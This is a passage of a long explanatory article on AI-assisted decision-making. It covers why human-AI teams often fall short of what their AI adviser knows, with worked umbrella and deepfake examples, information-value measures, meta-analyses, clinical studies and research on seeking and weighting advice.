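# Unused information in human-AI decisions: why teams fall short of what the AI knows

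## Decisions made with an AI adviser, and what they could achieve

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's output and then makes the final choice. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspected fractures. Judges see a risk score before they rule on bail, and people with a rash describe it to a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. The final choice is often left to a person because of law, professional ethics or caution. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychology have studied how good these decisions are, and how good they could have been if they had made the best use of all the information the person and the AI had.

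### An umbrella and a forecast

Someone about to leave the house sees some cloud and thinks rain is unlikely. She then opens a weather app, whose AI model puts the chance of rain at 60%, and decides whether to take an umbrella. In the standard arrangement for decisions with an AI adviser, the person may likewise form a view first, and then makes the decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. In some experiments, participants give their own answer before they see the AI's output, while in others they see the case and the output together.

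In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) assign payoffs to the same example. A payoff is the score a decision earns once the truth is known. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50 points, getting caught in the rain without one loses 100, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home loses 100p points on average and taking it loses 50(1 − p), so taking it is better whenever p is above one third. At 60%, taking it loses 20 points on average and leaving it loses 60. If her look at the sky suggested only a 20% chance, her own view and the app would point to different decisions, and the right choice would depend on how reliable each is and how much both are based on the same clouds.

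A signal is anything she can observe that bears on the unknown fact, such as the cloud, the temperature or the app's percentage. Guo and colleagues also count the person's own first judgment as a signal, because an analyst who later asks what the best possible decision would have been can use her hunch as evidence about the weather, just as he uses the forecast.

Many AI outputs are probabilities, which need their own kind of payoff. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for dry), where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Any report that differs from the forecaster's belief makes the expected score worse. A payoff with this property is called a proper scoring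 rule.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. If a weather app is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the app shows a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, an app that shows 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

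The usual hope for a person and an AI working together is complementary performance, which Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define as a team error smaller than the error of either one alone. They point out that this guarantees little, because an unskilled person and a bad model can meet the standard and still perform badly together. It is also impossible to check when the decision is made, because the calculation requires the true answers.

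### What it means for an AI to "know" something

People disagree about whether a computer program can know anything, but the experiments don't depend on the answer. "What the AI knows" could mean what is in the output on the screen, such as the app's 60%, which contains information about the weather whether or not anyone reads it. It could also include information the model would give if asked a better question. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about rain without naming the town may get a general remark about the season, when a more complete question would have produced a usable forecast. A model's internal numbers may also contain information that no question brings out, and researchers can look for it only by examining the model's workings directly.

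Information of that last kind cannot reach the decision, however well the person asks and listens. Here, "what the AI knows" therefore means any information that could improve the decision and that the model outputs, or would output if properly asked.

### Why a team should not do worse than its AI

The woman with the umbrella can copy the app every day and be exactly as accurate as the app, or ignore it and be as accurate as she was without it. The best way of using both sources must be at least as accurate as either policy, since both policies are among the ways of using them. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive a stronger result in a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions. A person who weighs the two sources correctly is at least as accurate as the better one, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence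 already contains all of the person's. They conclude that when a real team is less accurate than its AI, the cause must be the person's behavior, because the information was sufficient to match the AI.

That argument depends on the word "correctly". The ideal decision-maker against whom the team is measured knows how often each source errs and how much their errors overlap. Someone in her first half hour with an unfamiliar system knows neither, and copying the AI is an obvious policy only for a person with reason to think the AI is better. A shortfall therefore shows that the team left information unused, but not that the person was foolish.

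The argument also assumes that everyone values outcomes in the same way. A doctor who thinks missing a tumour is far worse than raising a false alarm will order tests for patients the software would have cleared. A researcher who counts only correct answers will record this as a loss, though the doctor would not.

The expectation still holds with those two reservations, which makes the experimental results hard to explain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an informative AI signal can even lower the quality of a person's decisions if she wrongly treats the signal as independent of the information she already had.

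### The meta-analysis that set the question

Individual experiments had produced conflicting results for years. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

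They measure effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a difference of about 2.3 points. Dividing by the standard deviation lets analysts pool results in different units, such as the share of images that people classify correctly and the error in their price estimates. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

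The teams did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the AI helped people, but the stronger partner working alone would have got better results.

On average, teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). People were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 81% and 90% at classifying images of birds.

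A team's accuracy minus its AI's accuracy equals the share of cases where the team was right and the AI wrong, minus the share where the team was wrong and the AI right. Useful departures from the AI outnumbered harmful ones by 17 cases in every hundred in the bird task, while harmful departures outnumbered useful ones by 4 in every hundred in the hotel review task. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a general theory on such counts. They sort decisions by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's judgment and the final answer were right, and prove that complementary performance depends on each partner's ability to correct the other's errors.

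Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters so much which partner is stronger because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. A more mundane explanation is that people stay close to their own opinion whichever partner is stronger, which does little harm when they are the better judge and a great deal when they are not. Data that Kong and colleagues analysed fit this second explanation fairly well. In the study, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the researchers estimate that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People also behaved in nearly the same way with both models. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people it helped, while people helped by Llama were about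 as accurate as Llama alone. Staying close to one's own opinion cannot be the full explanation, though, because people had to take a good deal of correct advice to reach 90% on the bird images.

Teams showed performance losses in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and appeared to show gains in creation tasks such as writing (g = 0.19). The gains could be due to chance, since the estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes. About 85% of the data came from decision tasks.

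The experiments differed so much that −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. The 0.64 may also be somewhat too high, since results from the smaller studies suggest that journals favoured findings that AI helped people. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better partner. Some participants also do better than the AI. In the experiment behind *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, though luck will account for some of them because the number of cases was limited.

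### Later evidence

Most of the systems in the 2024 data were older predictive models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) studied only generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. As of October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with hardly any overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to −0.20.

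The figure for the shortfall rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because few researchers had measured the AI on its own. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that a chatbot helped people but not how much of the chatbot's information they left unused. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the models in it are older than those now in use. The 2024 data showed losses where the AI outperformed the people it advised, and more teams will be in that position if newer models outperform people on more tasks.

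Medicine has the same gap in measurement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams but defined effectiveness inconsistently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Their pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy uses only two of these and is compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it. For fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* gives pooled sensitivities (the share of real fractures found) of 0.83 for unaided readers, 0.88 for aided readers and 0.89 for the AI alone. This order matches the general pattern, but only three studies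 covered aided readers, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The most serious challenge to the pessimistic reading is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with such feedback. In those conditions, teams slightly outperformed the better partner (g = 0.12), while teams without feedback slightly underperformed it (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

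No study in the set varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. Still, the complaint is relevant to the reservation about the ideal decision-maker, who knows how reliable each source is. Participants who never see the right answers have little chance of learning this, and the 2024 average may describe beginners better than a radiologist in her third year with the same software. Some writers use that average to argue for taking people out of such decisions altogether, but it isn't enough evidence on its own.

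### Where the information goes missing

The AI's information can be lost at several points before the decision, and any of these losses could happen to the woman with the umbrella. She might leave without opening the app. She might ask a chatbot instead, forget to mention that she is taking a train to the coast, and get a sound forecast for the wrong place. She might read the app's 60% forecast and dismiss it because the app was wrong last week. She might follow the app about as often as she should but on the wrong days, trusting it when the view from her window was the better guide and overruling it when the app was. She might also make a mistake that is harder to notice, which is to count the same evidence twice. The app's forecast and her own judgment may both be based on the same bank of cloud, and if she treats them as separate evidence, she will be surer than she should be.

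In nearly all the experiments behind the 2024 result, the procedure gave people the AI's input, so failing to consult it can explain little of the measured shortfall. More likely, people disbelieved the input, believed it in the wrong cases, or counted the same information twice. Outside the laboratory, people must also decide whether to ask the AI and what to ask, which can cause further losses.

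## Measuring the information a team leaves unused

An analyst can tell from a team's accuracy that something was lost, but not where. A radiologist who ignores her software and one who follows it on the wrong scans may make the same number of errors, though they need different help. To tell them apart, the analyst has to find out how much of the available information reached the final decision, regardless of how well the decision scored. Guo, Hartline and colleagues introduced a method for this in a short workshop paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), and developed it in the longer paper with the umbrella payoffs, which they had earlier circulated as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025).

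### The payoff of an ideal decision-maker

The method starts from a payoff and from the joint distribution of signals and truth, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. The ideal decision-maker knows this distribution. On seeing a signal, this imagined agent works out how probable each state of the world now is and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is the agent's average payoff over all the values v that a signal V can take:

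R(V) = Σ Pr(v) × (highest expected payoff available, given v)

Suppose a person and an AI judge whether videos are fake, and half of the videos are. The AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. Their errors on any given video are independent. The payoff is 1 minus the Brier score, so a perfect forecast earns 1.

With no signal, the best policy is to report 50% for every video, which scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With only the person's verdict, the best policy is to give that verdict a probability of 70%, which scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79 on average. The same calculation for the AI's verdict gives 0.84. With both verdicts, the best probability to report depends on whether they agree. The person and the AI agree on 62% of the videos (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and when they agree, both are right with probability 0.56/0.62, or 90.3%. On the other 38%, the AI is right with probability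 0.24/0.38, or 63.2%. Reporting these probabilities scores 0.857 on average.

The information value of a signal is R(V) minus the payoff with no signal. It is 0.04 for the person, 0.09 for the AI and 0.107 for the two together. The separate values add up to more than the joint value because a second opinion is worth less to someone who already has a good one, even if the errors in the two opinions are independent.

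*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of a signal in much the same way, as the loss it could prevent if used as well as possible. It also explains why an AI's test results are a poor guide to its worth in a team. When a new model scores higher on a benchmark, its value on its own has risen, but a team relies on the joint value of the model's signal and the person's, which may have risen by less.

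### Treating decisions as evidence

The calculation so far covers the information that people and AI could see. To find out what a person used, Guo and colleagues reason that any information she used must show up as variation in her decisions. If she gives the same answers to videos with flickering faces as to videos without them, the flicker played no visible part in her judgment.

They therefore hand her decisions, D, to the ideal decision-maker as one more signal. This reader of her answers doesn't see what she saw, but knows how often each of her answers has gone with each truth. R(D) is then the most that anyone could earn from her answers alone. The complementary information value of a further signal V is what it would add:

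R(D and V) − R(D)

In the video example, the AI's verdict would add 0.857 − 0.79 = 0.067 to the person's decisions, and her verdict would add 0.857 − 0.84 = 0.017 to the AI's. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same construction as a baseline for assessing what an explanation could add to people's decisions.

Guo and colleagues warn that a value near zero doesn't prove that the person used the signal. The signal may be useless, or she may have had another source with the same content. A high value is less ambiguous, because it means her answers leave out information that could have improved the decision.

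In practice nobody knows the joint distribution, so the analyst estimates it from past cases for which he has the signals, the decision and the truth. He trains one statistical model to predict the truth from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the signal. For each case he finds the decision with the highest expected payoff under each prediction, scores both decisions against the truth, and then averages each model's scores over the cases. The difference between the two averages is his estimate of the complementary information value. With a handful of yes-or-no signals, a table of frequencies can replace the statistical models. Images and text can take too many values for a table, so someone must first reduce them to a few labels or a short list of numbers.

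### Equal scores with different causes

Suppose the person now sees the AI's verdict and reports the average of the two probabilities. If both lean towards fake, she averages 80% and 70% and reports 75%. If the AI leans towards fake and she leans towards genuine, she averages 80% and 30% and reports 55%. When both verdicts are reversed, these reports become 25% and 45%. Her average payoff is 0.840, below the ideal 0.857, but her answers still contain all the information because each of the four numbers corresponds to a different pair of verdicts. A reader who sees 75% knows that both leaned towards fake and can report 90.3% instead, so R(D) equals the ideal 0.857.

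Another person with the same AI copies its verdicts and gives each one a probability of 80%. She also scores 0.840. Her percentages match how often the AI is right, so rescaling them can't improve them. But her answers no longer reflect her own view of the video, and no later adjustment to them can recover it.

The gap between the ideal payoff and the actual one therefore has two parts:

ideal payoff − actual payoff = [R(all signals) − R(D)] + [R(D) − actual payoff]

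The first bracket is information missing from the decisions, and the second is information that the decisions contain but express on a bad scale. The table adds a person who does badly on both. When she and the AI disagree, she tosses a coin to decide which of them to believe, and she always reports complete certainty.

| What the person does | Actual payoff | R(D) | Missing information | Bad scaling |
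|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two probabilities | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Copies the AI and reports 80% | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin in disagreements and reports 100% | 0.750 | 0.8125 | 0.045 | 0.0625 |

The coin-tosser is right on 75% of the videos, but she earns no more than someone who reports 50% every time without watching them.

An earlier paper from the same research group, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), divides losses in this way for people who read charts. It calls the loss from missing information belief loss and the rest optimization loss. With this division, a researcher can show that readers learned something from a chart even when their raw scores are worse than they would have been without it.

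Weather forecasters have long used an equivalent split for the Brier score, dividing it into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Resolution is large when the event happens much more often after some answers than after others. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty that measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The person who averages earns a payoff of 0.840, which is the 0.75 she would earn with no signal, plus 0.107 for resolution, minus 0.017 for reliability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split step by step and shows that resolution is the variance of a person's stated beliefs once an analyst has recalibrated them. Under the Brier payoff, that variance is the information value of her decisions.

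Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split from the Brier score to other proper scoring rules and to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the penalty miscalibration and defines it by comparing the forecast with the best calibrated forecast that uses the same information.

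Bad scaling is easy to repair in principle. With enough past cases, a hospital could convert a doctor's 75% into 90% without showing her anything new. Missing information is harder to repair because she has to take it into account before she decides. Separating the two problems also doesn't explain why the information is missing. When people can only choose between their own answer and the AI's, researchers can divide the loss differently, into reliance loss (following the AI too often or too rarely) and discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases).

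### Single cases, and signals that work only together

Complementary information value is an average, and an AI's output may help a great deal on some cases and not at all on others. Guo and colleagues therefore define a single-case version, the instance-level agent-complementary information value (ILIV). They take only the cases in which the signal had one particular value, and compare how well the ideal decision-maker performs on them when it knows both the person's decisions and that value with how well it would perform knowing only the decisions.

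Suppose the AI in the video example gives calibrated percentages instead of verdicts. On videos where it says 99%, someone who sees only the person's answers earns 0.79 on average, and someone who also sees the AI's percentage earns about 0.99, so the ILIV is 0.20. On videos where it says 50%, the ILIV is zero. Telling people to give the AI more attention would therefore be useful advice for the 99% videos but not for the 50% ones.

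Signals that are worthless individually can also be valuable together. If two fair coins are tossed, seeing just one leaves the chance that they landed on different sides at 50%, so either coin alone has an information value of zero. Seeing both settles the answer, which is worth 0.25 under the Brier payoff. An analyst who tested the coins separately would therefore discard both. Computer scientists call the relation between the coins and the answer XOR, for "exclusive or", and Guo and colleagues use it to illustrate this problem.

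Their remedy is the Shapley value, a game theory method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to value each player in a game. The analyst adds the signals one at a time, records how much each raises the payoff, and averages each signal's gains over every possible order. Whichever coin comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.25, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125. In the video example, the AI adds 0.09 if it comes first and 0.067 if it comes second, an average of about 0.079. The person's average is about 0.029.

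The calculation grows quickly, because seven yes-or-no features form 128 combinations and each further feature doubles the number. Guo and colleagues offer a shortcut that repeatedly picks whichever signal adds most to those already chosen. They write that it ranks signals as Shapley values would, provided that no signal becomes more valuable when combined with others. The coins break that condition, so the shortcut is unsafe in the cases that call for Shapley values. This may matter little in practice, since Guo and colleagues didn't observe such pairs in the tasks they examined. No method of this kind can measure the value of a signal that is useful only in combination with another that wasn't recorded.

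### What people left out when they judged deepfakes

The main demonstration uses data from *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), in which visitors to a website watched ten-second videos of unknown people talking and tried to spot deepfakes. Visitors rated each video on a slider that ran from certainly genuine to certainly a deepfake. They then saw an AI's probability for the same video and could move the slider again. The AI had won a competition with 2,116 entrants that ended in 2020.

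Guo and colleagues cite an accuracy of 65% for the AI in this study and put the number of participants at 5,524. The AI was right on 65% of the competition's 4,000 test videos, but on 80% of the 50 that Groh and colleagues drew from them for the experiment. According to Groh and colleagues, the 5,524 people took part in a different experiment, in which nobody saw an AI's prediction. The experiment with the AI had 9,492 participants, including 304 recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers.

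In the reanalysis, the maximum is the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get from using seven features of each video, people's first answers, the AI's predictions and people's revised answers. Relative to that maximum, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value (unrelated to the AI's 65% accuracy on the test videos), people's first answers about 15% and their revised answers about 30%. Although people saw the AI's predictions before revising their answers, their revised answers contained less than half as much information value as the predictions.

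These shares make the participants look worse than their accuracy does. The recruited participants were 66% correct alone and 73% correct with the AI's help, while the AI was 80% correct. When half the videos are fake and each answer is just "real" or "fake", the information value of the answers under the Brier payoff is roughly the square of the distance between their accuracy and 50%. The value is therefore 0.026 at 66% accuracy and 0.053 at 73%, so a gain of seven percentage points doubles it, as it did in the reanalysis. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the AI. The AI's measured share is larger than this implies, probably because its percentages also show which videos it is confident about and which it is nearly guessing on.

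People as a group had some of the missing information. When Groh and colleagues averaged the recruited participants' first answers to each video, the averages were right on 76% of the videos. The averages for unpaid visitors who had judged at least ten videos were right on 86%, more than the AI. The 15% describes single answers, which vary a good deal from person to person, and is a poor measure of what people in general can see in a video.

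The seven features help show what people's answers left out. Groh and colleagues had labelled by hand whether each video was grainy, blurry or dark, and whether it had a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction or a person with dark skin. In the workshop paper, a flickering face had the largest complementary information value of the seven over people's answers and the smallest over the AI's predictions. The AI's predictions already reflected the flicker, while people's answers reflected it too little. People did notice it, since Groh and colleagues found them about 24 percentage points more accurate at detecting a deepfake when a face flickered. But they may have given it too little weight or reacted to it only some of the time.

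The label for dark skin had the opposite pattern and added more to the AI's predictions than to people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that people used this information more than the AI did, which seems too strong. Skin colour doesn't make a video fake, so the label can help only indirectly. Deepfakes may happen to be more or less common among the 12 of the 50 videos that showed someone with dark skin. The label may also mark videos on which the AI errs more often. Groh and colleagues found the AI about 12 percentage points less accurate on those videos and people about 9 points less accurate, although the AI's difference could be due to chance. An ideal decision-maker who knows where the AI is weaker will trust it less there and make better decisions. A high complementary value over the AI's predictions may therefore reflect a flaw in the AI, and it is weak evidence about how people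 judged the videos.

The AI's help barely changed the complementary value of the features, apart from a slight improvement for the flickering face. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them. The data better fit the explanation that people mostly didn't use the predictions. If they had relied on the AI, their revised answers would have reflected the information about flicker in its predictions. In about three trials out of four, they left their answer unchanged, and the recruited participants spent a median of three seconds on the decision.

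The 65%, 15% and 30% all depend on the maximum payoff, which is the weakest part of the calculation. The seven labels omit most of what a video contains, such as a mouth that moves oddly, which would make the estimated maximum too low. The estimate could also be too high. More than 70,000 answers concern little more than 50 videos, and the AI's percentage and the seven labels together nearly identify each video. A statistical model could then learn the right answer for every video without learning anything that applies to new ones.

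The figures that Groh and colleagues give for each video allow a rough check of the published 65%. The AI's stated probabilities for the 50 videos have an average Brier payoff of about 0.913. This is 0.163 above the no-signal payoff of 0.75, or 65% of the distance to a perfect score. If the published 65% was calculated in a similar way, the maximum assumes nearly perfect detection, which would be unachievable on new videos. The ratio of 65% to 30% is more reliable than either figure alone, because the maximum cancels out.

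The ratio still applies only to these videos and this detector. Groh and colleagues also showed people deepfakes of two political leaders, which the AI gave a 2% and an 8% probability of being fake. After participants saw the 2% prediction, their accuracy on that video fell from 56% to 34%. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 current detectors on two sets of videos. People were more accurate on both sets, and on videos shot with mobile phones they scored 0.784 against the detectors' 0.537. With those detectors, the person may well have most of the information.

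### Chest X-rays and the choice of payoff

Information value also depends on the payoff. Suppose the woman with the umbrella puts the chance of rain at 60%, and her app will change that to 40% or 80% with equal probability. With the payoffs from the umbrella example, she should take the umbrella whenever the chance is above one third. She takes it in both cases, so the app is worth nothing to her. If she also lost 100 points for carrying it on a dry day, she would leave it at home at 40%, and the same app would gain her 10 points on average. Under the Brier payoff, the app is worth 0.04. Each value is correct for its payoff, but an analyst who uses the Brier payoff for convenience may report unused information that no sensible person would have acted on.

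In medicine the right payoff is often unclear. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. They therefore check all payoffs at once. When the unknown fact is a yes or a no, an analyst can build any payoff out of simple ones, which they call V-shaped scoring rules, in which the decision-maker has two options and switches between them at a single threshold. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much under every payoff. The statistician David Blackwell introduced this way of ordering signals in 1951. Many pairs of signals can't be ordered this way, because one is better at low thresholds and the other at high ones. The analyst then has to choose a payoff.

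They apply the check to AI models that detect heart problems on chest X-rays, to see which one would add most to radiologists' judgments. The models had similar accuracy, but at every threshold VisionTransformer had the highest complementary information value over the radiologists' judgments and Inception v3 had the lowest. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. With a sample of past cases that included its radiologists' judgments, it could choose the model whose predictions contained more of the information they had missed, without first having to agree on how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

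The models' information values differed only slightly, though, and such estimates depend on the statistical model used to compute them. On the same X-ray task, Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the image data as 0.086 with a linear model, 0.108 with boosted decision trees and 0.076 with a small neural network. The highest estimate is more than 40% above the lowest. They prefer the trees, which had the smallest calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies). But the neural network had the best accuracy and the best Brier payoff, so choosing the estimator by either of those measures would have produced the lowest value.

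They have a theoretical reason for their preference, a proof that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, miscalibration can distort the estimate by at most twice the calibration error. The trees had a calibration error of 0.026, so the distortion could be up to 0.052, about half of the estimated value. For the linear model the limit is 0.078, nearly the whole of its estimate. These are worst cases, and the real distortions are probably much smaller. Comparing several AI models with the same estimator also produces similar errors for each, so the ranking is more reliable than the values themselves. A hospital would still benefit from repeating the comparison with a second estimator before relying on a small difference.

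### Is the ideal decision-maker a fair standard?

If complementary information value is useful for real people, they should gain more from an AI that has more of it. Guo and colleagues looked for this in existing data from 1,088 people, who answered yes-or-no questions, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. The questions came from four tasks, labeled art, sarcasm, census and cities in the dataset.

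| Task | AI's complementary information value | Fall in people's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The measure predicts the improvement across the four tasks only loosely, although they write that it does predict it. The AI had the most to add on art, and people improved most there, but people gained more than twice as much on cities as on census, even though the AI had less to add on cities. A house-price experiment, in which Guo and colleagues deliberately varied the AI's complementary value, is better evidence that the measure predicts improvement. In the four tasks, people gained between 12% and 37% of what the AI could have added for an ideal decision-maker.

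Percentages like this are low partly because the standard is an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable the system is, which newcomers cannot know. The recruited participants in the deepfake experiment judged about 20 videos each, too few to learn how much to trust the detector on blurry footage or on scenes with two people.

The standard is too generous in other cases. Someone who is wrong about every video gives perfectly informative answers, because a reader who knows her record can reverse them all. R(D) measures the value of her answers to that reader, whether or not she understood anything. The two-part split correctly attributes her whole loss to bad scaling, but "information present in the decision" is an odd way to describe what she achieved.

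Pooling different people's answers can have the opposite effect. One person may write 90% for a mild suspicion while another writes 60% when nearly sure. Each uses the scale consistently, but someone who sees the numbers without the names cannot tell a strong 60% from a weak one. Some of their information will then look missing only because they use the scale differently. An analyst could avoid this by estimating R(D) separately for each person, but 20 answers per person are too few.

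Guo and colleagues argue that finding out how much a signal could improve decisions requires defining the best performance it allows. They don't assume that people reason like the ideal decision-maker. The standard works well as an upper limit on what people could gain from the signal. If the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from it, alone or combined with others, there is little point in redesigning a screen to draw attention to it. Only an experiment can establish how much of a large potential gain a clinician with ten minutes per patient will get.

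## Not consulting, not following, and following the wrong advice

A clinician with ten minutes per patient may never open the software that could have helped her. If she does open it, she may give its output too little weight, or follow it for patients where it is wrong.

### Advice that nobody opens

*Seeking advice* reports that most research on advice concerns what people do with it once they have it. In a hospital, someone first has to decide to consult the advice.

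*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 42% chance after one hour and 21% after four.

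Yesil blames fatigue, which plausibly explains the decline within a shift but not why doctors used the system less in the last week than in the first. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors came to feel that the output rarely changed what they did. They were also selective. Their odds of using the system were about three times as high when the decision involved a radiology consultation.

It is unclear whether patients were worse off. They stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, but length of stay is a poor measure of whether the doctors' decisions were right. An output can also be clinically appropriate but contain nothing new to the doctor, in which case nothing is lost by ignoring it. When the output does contain something new, the loss grows with the number of cases skipped. In the earlier video example, the AI's verdict would add 0.067 to the person's decisions. If she looks at it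 for only 30% of the videos, and the ones she skips are no different from the rest, she loses 70% of that value, about 0.047, not counting any loss from trusting the AI too much or too little.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, examined seeking advice separately from using it. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw advice the researchers had written beforehand, and made a final forecast, which counted for 75% of the score. In ten of the rounds, participants could see a "personal AI" recommendation only by typing a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten.

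Much of that fall came from people who tried to enter a code and failed. Participants attempted the ten-character codes in 42% of rounds, not far below the 54% for the shortest codes. When they had only eight seconds, 31 of 58 attempts failed. A hospital that counted only completed log-ins would mistake doctors who tried and failed to log in for doctors with no interest in the AI.

People also varied widely around the averages. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the personal AI's advice in the ten rounds, while three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never saw the advice, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it twice. If everyone had been equally likely to see it in each round, the expected numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Seeking advice was apparently more a personal habit than a fresh choice in each round.

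The codes mostly got longer as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the decline. Participants could also see another AI's recommendation throughout these rounds, and they would probably have made more effort to get the advice if they had no other source.

### Too little weight

Psychologists use judge-adviser experiments to study how people use advice. The participant, or judge, estimates a quantity, such as the calories in an orange, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between that estimate and her first one. If her first estimate is 40 calories, the adviser's is 80 and her final answer is 52, she has moved 12 calories across a gap of 40, so the weight is 0.3.

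In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) wrote that people usually give other people's opinions less weight than their own, a pattern they called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* calls this underweighting the most consistent finding in the area. Yaniv (2012) sets out one explanation, that people know their own thoughts but not the adviser's. He also reports that people give their advisers about the same total weight whether they have two, four or eight. A judge with eight independent advisers as good as herself should give her own estimate only one ninth of the weight, so the underweighting gets worse as the number of advisers grows.

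How much discounting costs depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the judge and the adviser make independent errors that average out to zero. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error of her final answer is

(1 − w)² × (her own squared error) + w² × (the adviser's squared error)

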